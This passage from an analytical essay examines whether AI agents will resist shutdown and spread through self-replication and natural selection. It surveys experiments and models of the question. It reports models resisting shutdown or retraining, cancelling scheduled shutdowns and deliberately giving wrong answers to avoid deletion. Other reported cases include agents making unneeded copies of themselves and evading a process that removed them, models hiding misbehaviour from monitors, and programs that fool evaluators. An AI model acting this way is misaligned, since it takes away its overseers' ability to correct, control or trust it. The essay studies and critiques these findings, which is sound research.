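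Gallow's argument and Turner's theorem both concern random goals, whereas developers train their agents. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to allow for this in 2023. They assumed that an agent learns a reward function that produces the right behaviour in every situation it met in training, and that all such functions are equally likely. In a new situation, the swapping argument then works as before, and most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that current models carry what they have learned over to new cases, much as a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an albino snake merely because the case never came up before. He is right that this makes it implausible that all the functions are equally likely. But developers also reward agents for finishing long jobs despite obstacles, and an agent might carry that lesson over and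 treat a shutdown as another obstacle.

An agent could even want to be shut down. In the toy case, a quarter of the agents do best by stopping. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. Under certain assumptions about rational choice, the agent will prevent the press if it expects to do better running, and will press the button itself if it expects to do better switched off. Thorstad adds that a request to stop is evidence that something is going wrong, so an agent that cares about the results may come to prefer shutdown when asked to stop. Agents like this would make good products, but they would do little to prevent other agents from forming a population, because once they switch themselves off, only the other agents are left running.

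Thorstad also mainly doubts a stronger claim than the one needed here, namely that agents would resist shutdown even if continuing to run would cause an existential catastrophe and people were urgently asking them to stop. The agents in the bicycle shop never received such a request, and steps 1 and 2 are nearly enough to explain why they kept paying the rent.

### Foraging and fighting in a simulated world

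*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) looks for survival behaviour in agents without an assigned goal. Its simulation resembles Sugarscape, a computer model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay still, gains 50 by reaching food, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also share energy, kill a nearby agent and take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The prompt gave the agents these rules but no goal.

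When food was plentiful and fighting was impossible, agents built on GPT-4o-mini began to reproduce, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. The researchers then tested eight models under harsher conditions, placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%, and the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. These rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials and that GPT-4o attacked in five.

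Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt cut GPT-4o's attacks to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's change suggests that its earlier aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than game-playing. The opposite conclusion is at least as plausible, because a remark about games should not change a real instinct but would change how a model continues a story. The original prompt already read much like a survival game. In the researchers' printed example, the agent's status included its age in "steps survived" and a list of its descendants.

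In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure. On a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When a lethal poison zone lay in the way, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still went ahead every time. The models that went ahead got about half as far as they had on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them. An agent that cared only about the treasure might also have avoided the poison, so the refusals do not show that these models valued survival above the task.

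The simulation shows that some models will reproduce and protect themselves when a situation looks like a struggle for existence, but it is weak evidence about what they would do as customer-service agents for a company.

### Copying under operational pressure

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a setting much closer to ordinary work. They gave agents control of a cluster of servers running Kubernetes, a widely used program for starting and stopping services across many machines. They told each agent that it was one of these services and had to keep its workload at a healthy level. They didn't mention copying, but an overloaded agent could start more copies of itself, and three instances in total were enough to handle the load. They gave each of 21 models ten trials, counting a few models twice because they ran them with and without a reasoning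 step.

The paper reports that over half of the agents showed a strong tendency towards "uncontrolled" self-replication. The team counted any trial in which an agent made more copies than the task needed, so the term doesn't imply copying without limit. In the workload test, 14 of the 21 models did this at least once, and seven did it in half or more of their trials. Qwen2.5 72B made too many copies in every trial, averaging 6.6 new ones, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 always made exactly two.

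Much of the overshooting looks like poor judgement about when the job was done. In one trial, Qwen3 8B added a copy and saw no improvement. Its reasoning included two possible explanations, that the new copy was not ready yet or that the readings were out of date, and the agent checked before adding more. A drive to multiply would not explain this check. The same model overshot in seven trials without the reasoning step and five with it, but that difference is too small to rely on.

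Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether a threat of shutdown would make agents copy themselves more often. They first told four models not to use the cluster's resources, and the share of trials in which o4-mini copied itself fell from 90% to 20%. When they added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced, the share rose to 30%. They describe this as a worrying tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but the rise amounts to one extra trial out of ten. The threat did not change how often the other three models copied themselves. Under the ban, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did so, Qwen3 32B did so in nine trials out of ten, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all ten, although the team reports that the Claude models obeyed the ban.

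A second setting put the agents under more direct pressure. An automated process kept removing copies of the agent to free up resources, while the agent's "primary mission", according to its instructions, was to keep its service continuously available. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate group of copies that the process would leave alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in four, while 14 of the 21 models never did. Some agents kept adding copies to the group that the process was shrinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash started 90 copies over ten trials but succeeded in only two. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been restrained in the workload test, made more copies than it needed in nine of ten trials.

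These termination-threat results also appear in the February 2026 risk report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The figures are identical, so the report describes the same experiment, not a replication.

The agents in this setting were following their instructions, and an agent that obeyed perfectly would have escaped. The results are therefore little evidence of whether models want to survive, but they do show a practical problem. One part of an organisation can tell an agent to stay available while another part runs software that removes it. The agent may then treat that software as an obstacle to following its instructions, even if no one has given it any concern for itself.

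### Tests on current models

The models in those experiments are now old. *SurvAIval*, from November 2026, tested 15 models, including several current ones, in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person leaves the agent to decide something that affects its future. In one, an agent in a hospital pharmacy finds that its dose checks are faulty and has to file an incident report that will get it deactivated. The paper counted an episode as self-preservation if the agent prevented, delayed or reversed its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever its reason.

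Agents did so in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those cases the person did not get the outcome they needed. The rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also had some of the lowest rates. If self-preservation simply increased with general ability, as Omohundro's argument might suggest, these strong recent models should have had some of the highest.

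The headline rate also combines different kinds of behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. The researchers count this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, though many people would be glad to have an agent check with them before deleting itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour was more troubling. In 46% of its cases it acted directly on the mechanism that would have removed it, for example by cancelling a scheduled shutdown, and in nearly nine in ten it blocked the outcome the person needed.

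In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found a much lower rate in less dramatic situations. They gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. In one task, the agent had to finish some analyses before its machine was due to be decommissioned, and it could request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. Other tasks involved borrowing another team's budget or leaving hidden notes for future sessions. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases.

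When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that an agent could finish the task only by breaking the rules, the rate at which agents took the shortcut rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agent that the stakes were existential had no comparable effect. This pattern fits an instrumental explanation better than a general attachment to survival. But several of the tasks concern resources rather than survival, so the 5.1% can't be compared directly with the 26.4% in *SurvAIval*.

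### Obedience, confusion, role-play and learned text

In many of these experiments, the simplest explanation is that the agent was trying to do the task it was given. This explains nearly all the copying in the Kubernetes tests. It also explains most of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, though there the agents put the task ahead of a rule.

Obedience does not explain all the resistance in *SurvAIval*, which varied the agent's fate and its task separately. In the basic scenarios, agents resisted and cited their own fate as the reason in 10% of episodes, and the task in 12%. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, resistance citing its own fate fell to 3%, while resistance citing the task did not change. When someone else could reliably do the work, resistance citing the task roughly halved, and resistance citing the agent's own fate did not change. Both kinds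 of resistance therefore seem to exist, and each fell under a different change, as one would expect if they had different sources.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from pairs of scenarios that differ only in what is at stake. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers in a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in only 5% when the score had no consequences. Other pairs suggest motives other than self-interest. When a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% if the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also bent the rules of a cost-cutting exercise in 51% of episodes to save themselves and in 64% to save an ordinary tool. That difference may be due to chance, but because agents protected the tool at least as often, the 51% is not strong evidence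 of self-preservation.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) uses a similar control and reports that models judged the same upgrade differently depending on whether they were the system being replaced. They favoured themselves most when the successor was only slightly better.

Confusing instructions explain another part of the results. The agents that Zhang, Yu and colleagues told not to use the cluster's resources still had to relieve an overloaded service, which is hard to do without using resources. In tests of shutdown requests, agents also sometimes carry on after being told to stop, usually more often when they can't verify who sent the instruction. In *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), where agents could verify the sender, seven models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the setting.

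In the remaining cases, where an agent seems to act on its own behalf, the main candidate explanations are instrumental reasoning and a disposition learned from human text. Masumori and Ikegami favour the second. They suggest that people's writing about decisions reflects instincts shaped by evolution, and that models pick up these habits when they learn to predict human writing. If so, natural selection would have produced the disposition after all, but in humans rather than in the models. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) offers some support for this mechanism. It trained models on short answers that defended an AI's continued operation, for example by mentioning the unfinished work that a shutdown would lose. In longer conversations about shutdown and replacement, the models then argued for keeping themselves running. Training on text alone can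 therefore produce the behaviour, but this training was too concentrated to show how much of the behaviour comes from ordinary text.

Role-play is closely related, since a prompt that puts a model in the place of a threatened machine may lead it to continue a familiar story. This would explain why one sentence about a game changed GPT-4o's behaviour so much. The effect of role-play is less clear in *SurvAIval*, where telling agents they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 27B called the episode a test in at least 95% of the reasoning the researchers examined, but still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of episodes, respectively. Suspecting a test therefore does not prevent the behaviour. Role-play remains a possible explanation, since an agent that thinks the scene is fictional may play along.

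Asking agents for their reasons is not enough to determine why they act to keep themselves running. For instance, gpt-oss-120b reasoned mainly about its own survival in 35 of its self-preserving episodes, but told the person so in only 17 of them. The experiments also can't show a tendency toward self-preservation that came from selection among AI agents, because they did not follow competing lineages long enough for selection to produce one.

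### What depends on the cause

Knowing why an agent has a goal of surviving helps a lot in predicting what it will do next. Suppose the bicycle seller remembers his agents and wants to get rid of them. If they keep running because he told them to, he can withdraw the instruction. If they keep running so that they can serve the shop, closing the shop should be enough, but switching off a single server won't be, because the other agent will still have a reason to replace it. If they are acting out a story about a machine that fights for its life, his choice of words could matter more than anything he does to the shop, and a plain request might work where a dramatic farewell would not. If they keep running because selection left them with a disposition to do so, he can't count on any of these methods and may have to find every server.

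The cause of the behaviour matters much less for the harm it does. The hosting company loses the same computing time to an unwanted copy whether that copy is obeying an old instruction or imitating a character from a film. *SurvAIval* points out that an agent that only plays a character with a survival instinct can still do real damage once it has tools. The cause affects the harm mainly through how long the behaviour lasts. An instruction such as "keep the service available until Friday" expires, while "keep the shop running" does not. If some copies in a population stop and others carry on, those that carry on make the next copies.

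## Natural selection among copied AI systems

The third premise is that people will build self-replicating agents that keep themselves running, or that such agents will arise without being planned. Natural selection is the main way they could arise unplanned, as with the agents that happened to renew their servers early.

### What selection needs

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out before applying them to AI:

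- *Variation*: the individuals in a population differ in their make-up or behaviour.
- *Differential reproduction*: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
- *Heredity*: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that cause the difference.

The conditions for natural selection don't require genes or living cells, so software can meet them. An agent that copies only its weights barely meets them, because computers copy files almost perfectly and every copy has the same weights. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they multiply without varying.

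Agents vary more easily because much of what governs their behaviour is text they can rewrite. If the bicycle shop's agent adds a line to its notes after an outage, its later copies start with that line. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, include prompts, memories, tools, code and *adapters* (small files of extra weights that adjust a model) among the things a lineage could inherit. Variation could come from rewriting any of these, training a model further or merging it with another. Some of this has already happened in the replication experiments, where copies of the worm rewrote parts of their own code and Anthropic's agents left notes that made later copies more successful.

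Heredity fails if every new copy starts from the original files, because an improvement then disappears along with the agent that made it. Agents can also pass a useful line to agents that are not their descendants. Boudry and Friederich point out that this *horizontal transmission* mixes lineages and weakens natural selection. But it doesn't eliminate selection. Bacteria often swap genes and still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

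Natural selection requires that agents reproduce at different rates because of a trait, not by luck. If a hosting company goes bankrupt and a thousand agents shut down as a result, the agents hosted elsewhere survive by luck, unless they chose their company based on inherited notes.

Suppose that there are 10,000 agents like the one in the bicycle shop, and that 1% of them have a line in their notes telling them to pay the rent a week early. Both kinds copy themselves at the same rate. Missed payments, outages and owners who pull the plug remove 10% of the ordinary agents each day, but only 8% of the early payers. The ratio of early payers to ordinary agents then grows each day by a factor of $0.92/0.90$, or about 1.022, and after $t$ days the early payers' share is

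$$\frac{(0.92/0.90)^t}{99 + (0.92/0.90)^t}.$$

The shares don't depend on how fast the agents copy themselves, but the totals do. If each kind adds 10% a day before the losses, the numbers are roughly these:

| Day | Ordinary agents | Early payers | Early payers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| 100 | 3,600 | 330 | 8% |
| 200 | 1,300 | 1,090 | 45% |
| 300 | 490 | 3,580 | 88% |

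The number of ordinary agents falls by 1% a day while the number of early payers grows by 1.2%. The total therefore drops from 10,000 to about 2,400 over the first 200 days, then passes 10,000 again before day 400. Someone counting only the total during the first 200 days would think the problem was solving itself. If each new copy had a 1% chance of getting the line instead of inheriting it, the early payers' share would stay close to 1% and the population would die out.

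Instead of paying early, an agent could gain the two-point advantage by ignoring shutdown messages, or by doing its job so well that nobody wants to switch it off. The arithmetic is the same, but the resulting agents are very different. Most of the dispute about AI evolution is over which of these traits would give agents the advantage.

### Tierra and Avida

Biologists and computer scientists have watched selection act on self-copying programs since the early 1990s. In Tierra, built by the ecologist Thomas Ray, short programs copied themselves, with occasional random errors, in a shared block of computer memory and competed for space and processor time. Ray wrote the first of these programs but did not design the behaviours that evolved from it. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) notes that parasites appeared spontaneously, as programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used those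 of their neighbours. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, adds that parasites of the parasites followed, as did deception and evolutionary arms races.

In Avida, a later system, the experimenters also rewarded programs for carrying out logical operations, which makes it more like breeding. The programs sometimes evolved in ways the experimenters had tried to prevent. Joel Lehman and colleagues retold one such case in a 2020 collection of surprises from digital evolution. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the fast ones. The population still sped up, because some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's inputs.

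Programs this simple have no goals in any ordinary sense, so both systems show that parasitism and something very like deception can arise without intent. But Tierra was about as favourable to such traits as an environment can be. Success there depended only on making copies, and no one wanted the programs to be useful, whereas people do want AI agents to be useful.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

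Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition would make AI systems selfish all the same. By "selfish" he means that they further their own survival and spread at the expense of others, whatever they may or may not feel. As Boudry and Friederich present it, his argument runs as follows:

1. Firms and governments compete, so they adopt the most effective AI agents they can get and hand over more and more decisions to them.
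2. AI systems differ from one another, people retain and copy some of their features more than others, and later systems inherit those features. Lewontin's conditions therefore hold.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Helping others evolves only in special circumstances, for instance when the others are relatives or will return the favour.
4. Those circumstances are unlikely to hold for AI systems that are far more capable than people.
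5. So the systems that spread will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

The essay *the selfish machine* illustrates the second step with familiar products. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini differ from one another, GPT-2 led to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the market eliminates the less successful systems. None of these systems copied itself, so if the argument works, it already applies to today's AI industry, and an agent that can copy itself would only speed up the process.

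### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and breeders have long killed dogs that bit people, or at least kept them from having puppies. This selected for gentleness and obedience. Hendrycks's third step is true of wolves because nobody chooses which wolves reproduce, but not of populations in which somebody makes that choice.

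Biologists usually call animals *domesticated* if people control their reproduction, and *feral* if the animals escape that control. Boudry and Friederich argue that today's AI systems are domesticated by this standard, because developers decide which systems to train, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from competition in the wild among slightly different copies of GPT-4. Developers also have reason to get rid of any systems that seem deceptive or power-seeking.

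They also use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, small random changes pass from parent to child and selection happens without foresight. AI engineers, by contrast, make large changes on purpose, copy ideas from rival companies and select systems with some foresight.

Competition between companies doesn't necessarily undo this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it and a disaster can ruin a company. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power. They concede that AI has many more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand. But they reply that AI will be tested in more ways because it has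 more uses, and that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

They do not equate "domesticated" with "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI systems to kill. Such systems would still be domesticated, because people would choose which ones to copy.

This convincingly answers the claim that any competitive market must breed selfish AI. It is a less convincing reason to expect agents that don't try to keep running, because an agent can be both obedient and persistent. The bicycle seller would like an agent that does what he says and gets through an outage without waking him. If he and other owners choose agents for both traits, persistence will spread even while humans remain in full control.

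Another objection is that an agent might understand how people are selecting it and hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this risks being circular, since the agent must already be selfish to hide its selfishness. But that initial selfishness could come from something other than selection. In some tests in *SurvAIval*, agents deliberately gave wrong answers when a high score would have led to their deletion. If that disposition came from human writing, selection would only have to preserve it, which is much easier than creating it.

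### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took the other side in *PNAS* in April 2026. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes *breeder scenarios*, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem scenarios*, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. The two sides disagree about how securely people control AI.

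Müller and his co-authors think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. Breeders selected cattle for traits like the taste of their milk, which has no effect on whether a farmer can control the herd, while developers select AI for intelligence, which does. A press release on the paper, HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, adds that any imperfect control will select most strongly for whatever evades it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. AI could be dangerous even if it is less intelligent than people, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals with no intelligence.

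Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program's skills apply only to chess. Developers now compete to build agents that can administer servers, find security flaws and keep long tasks on track, which are skills an agent would need to replicate itself. Boudry is right that building these skills into an agent doesn't give it a motive to escape, but it does reduce the protection that people get from the agent's incompetence.

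The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from open-weight models. Anyone can modify and copy such a model, so thousands of users and companies do the selecting, which Müller and his co-authors find "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for hacking skill. Boudry answers that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders with no common plan. He thinks the breeders' differing aims made a single selfish type less likely to emerge. This argument works for traits on which people's wishes differ, such as a dog's coat or temperament, but not for survival, which all dog owners wanted for their dogs.

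Müller and Boudry also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the better variants produce the next generation. Müller and his co-authors think current research of this kind is gradually moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that two sets of programming problems, both chosen by people, largely determine which agents have descendants. He is right to call this breeding, even though the agents write the variations themselves.

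Boudry argues that a model that seems to deceive is usually continuing a story, and that selection works against deception anyway because developers retrain models caught deceiving. Retraining doesn't always have that effect, because developers can select only against behaviour they can see. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

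Boudry made a shorter version of his case in a letter to *PNAS*, and the journal published a response on 2 July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people can judge complicated AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so rare but catastrophic failures can escape testing. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable protection against irreversible harm. As evidence that the threat is close, they cite the Fudan and Palisade experiments on self-replication. They grant that evolution did not produce those results, but say that such abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible. However, Palisade's agents were following instructions, so that study does not show an agent escaping its breeders' control.

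Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also judged by outward behaviour, and that excessive precaution also harms people, such as those who died from coal smoke because their countries rejected nuclear power. His comparison with dogs overlooks scale, because a developer who misjudges a model may release the same flaw in millions of copies rather than in a single animal.

For this threat model, the two sides' agreement matters more than their dispute. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems which reproduced without supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations could come to strive for self-preservation and resist being switched off. Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and would be very hard to eliminate completely. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, while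 Müller and his co-authors would go further and put all copying of AI under central control.

Boudry doesn't expect a catastrophe, though. He foresees a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs, unlike wolves, descend from tame animals and keep many tame habits. A feral AI lineage would likewise start with whatever docility its developers had trained into it. How long that docility would last depends on how fast selection works, and Boudry writes of "millions of rounds of selection and reproduction" before AI systems would have drives of their own.

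### Selection in a simulated market

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that selection can change the behaviour of AI agents much faster than that. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems for money in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token it produced.

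When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters' software replaced it. The software picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to the replacement. The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they were doing, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The team ran each market ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

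To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the market that fined mistakes, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the market that charged for tokens. At the start, the average agent in each market lost a little over 200 units a round. By the last round, accuracy in the first market had risen from 37% to 94%. In the second, the average answer had shrunk from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. The second market didn't reward wrong answers, but accuracy fell because working through a multiplication takes tokens, and the surviving prompts, including one that read "You are a silent calculator", told the agents not to do it.

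The researchers also ran a neutral version, in which the software chose at random which two agents to remove each round and which to copy. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the change was not statistically significant, but it may mean that Claude tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore have come from the rewriting. The rewriting cannot explain the collapse in the second market, because that change went in the opposite direction.

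This took very little selection. On average, the software replaced about 19 agents per run in the market with fines for mistakes and about 50 in the one with charges for tokens. Even the second figure amounts to replacing the population only two or three times. Selection worked this quickly because Claude could already answer either carefully or curtly, and a few words in the prompt determined which. Boudry's guess of millions of rounds may be fair for building a drive from nothing, but it is a poor guide to how long one disposition takes to displace another when the model already has both.

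The experiment is much weaker evidence about survival goals. The agents couldn't see their balances, avoid bankruptcy on purpose or make copies of themselves. Curt answers helped an agent survive even though it wasn't trying to. An agent disposed to protect its own survival would try to prevent an approaching bankruptcy, for example by looking for cheaper computing power or asking its owner for more credit. A follow-up that let agents see their balances and act on them could test whether selection favours that behaviour too.

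Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to Hendrycks's selfish ones, and acknowledge that the comparison fits best where customers can't or don't check the answers. The agents thrived only because the market paid for wrong answers, and most customers who checked the sums would leave. The set-up was also closer to a breeder scenario than to an ecosystem, since the experimenters wrote the rules and their software did all the copying.

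Other experiments that Pilgrim and colleagues describe show that competition among agents can lead to different results. Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game about giving to others for ten generations. After each generation, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. In 2026, Ying and colleagues simulated a contest for contracts in which agents that kept rewriting their own instructions began to misrepresent their abilities, and this won them more contracts. Those agents changed by reflecting on their results, without selection between lineages, but a lineage could inherit such instructions as easily as any others.

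### Mathematical models of AI evolution

In the worked example, the agents keep the same traits and only the proportion of each type changes. Three mathematical papers from 2026 cover agents that redesign themselves or whose success depends on how people respond.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that write their own successors. Random mutation in animals makes small changes that later mutations can undo, but a self-designing AI may produce a successor quite unlike itself. Harris therefore represents evolution as a tree that keeps branching and never returns to an earlier program. Each program has a fixed probability of designing each possible successor. People can't control what a program designs, but they decide its *fitness*, which is the amount of computing power its descendants get. The model leaves out communication between AI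 systems, and its programs cannot adjust their designs in response to what people or other programs do.

Fitness does not have to increase in this model, since a program may design worse and worse successors. A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. Suppose one program gets enough computing power for three successors, but each of its descendants gets enough for only one. Another program gets enough for one successor, but each of its descendants gets enough for two. The second line is ahead by the fourth generation. Harris proves that fitness does reach the highest attainable value under the further assumptions that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself.

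Harris's result about deception bears on the domestication argument. If deceiving human evaluators adds to the computing power that a program gets through real ability, evolution selects for both. A program that deserves a score of 70 but tricks its evaluators into adding 20 beats an honest program that deserves 85, even though people control all the resources. The proof assumes that deception gets a program more computing power, which Boudry denies, so it can't settle their disagreement. It does show that controlling reproduction isn't enough if the people in control can be fooled. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment.

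*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows what can go wrong with tests as well. It compares three ways a population can adapt when its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, individuals never change, and the better-adapted ones leave more offspring. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best.

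To measure how badly a lineage is adapted, Lo and Zhao use a simple choice between two actions. Imagine that each agent in a lineage rents from one of two hosting companies. Every month, one company removes all its agents, while those at the other make copies as usual. Company A is the safe one with probability $p$, and a fraction $f$ of the lineage rents there. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if $f = p$, and otherwise its average logarithmic growth falls short each month by

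$$p \log \frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

If company A is safe 80% of the time, a lineage that splits evenly between the companies grows about 18% less per month than one that keeps 80% of its agents with A. A lineage that keeps every agent with A does worse still, because the first bad month there wipes it out. Selection can therefore produce a population that appears to be hedging its bets, although no agent in it is doing so.

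Darwinian evolution can be very slow if the right behaviour starts out rare. In the example of the early payers, a variant that starts at 1% of the population takes about 210 days to reach half, and one that starts at one in a million takes about 630. With Lamarckian evolution, an agent that misses a payment can make a note to pay early, and all its later copies will pay early too. Lo and Zhao prove that if learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution. AI agents can evolve in all three ways, so biological timescales are a poor guide to how long a feral lineage would take to adapt.

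Faster adaptation does not always benefit the agents' developers. If the agents evaluate their variants against the wrong target, trying more variants only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance improves. In the model, selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. For agents outside human control, that correction would not be reassuring, because selection would favour whichever agents left the most surviving copies. Agents that judged their variants by how well they survived would gradually displace those that still judged them by how well they served customers.

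In their other paper, on coevolution, Lo and Zhao model when selection would favour AI that helps people. Each instance of an AI system in the model either spends some of its resources serving people, which they call *aligned* behaviour, or spends them all making more instances. Occasionally a shared failure hits a whole lineage at once, and people restore some of the instances afterwards. If people mostly restore the instances that helped them, selection can favour helping even though it slows growth in normal times.

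When restoration is the only help that people give, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

$$\frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1},$$

or zero if this is negative and 100% if it is above one. Here $p$ is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, $c$ is the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up to help people, and $s$ (which must be above one half) is how accurately people direct their restoration to helpful instances. The ratio $h_A/h_H$ compares the lineage's ability to restore itself with people's ability to restore it.

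Suppose failures strike in 2% of generations and helping uses 5% of an instance's resources. If people target perfectly and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours 40% aligned behaviour. If people target with only 80% accuracy, this share falls to about 7%, and below about 78% accuracy it is zero. With perfect targeting, the share reaches zero once the lineage can restore itself about 41% as well as people can.

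Selection can also make people less willing to check which systems deserve help. Checking takes effort, but everyone benefits from aligned AI, so people have an incentive to leave it to others. Harsh penalties can also backfire, because if people judge imperfectly, a lineage may do better by looking aligned or evading control than by complying.

Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms people and that the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant. Their model therefore can't show that selection would lead to disaster, only what would follow if such behaviour were harmful. The model is still useful for assessing Boudry's remark that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In the model, AI that can't restore itself never drives the human population to zero, because it declines along with the people it depends on. This limit doesn't apply to AI that can restore itself.

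In the model, domestication is also a matter of degree. Boudry and Friederich ask who controls reproduction, and that control could shift gradually from humans to the agents as a lineage's agents come to need less help after a failure. Nobody has estimated $h_A/h_H$ for real agents. In the bicycle shop, the ratio rose on the weekend when the agent rented a second server, and the owner had no reason to object because the server kept his shop open.

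## Why people and firms would build agents that support themselves

Natural selection can only work on agents that already exist, and people will have built the first of them. The third premise could also come true more directly, if people deliberately build agents that copy themselves and keep themselves running. They wouldn't need unusual motives, because a business that wants cheap and reliable service has good reasons to add the necessary features one at a time.

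### How competition rewards delegation

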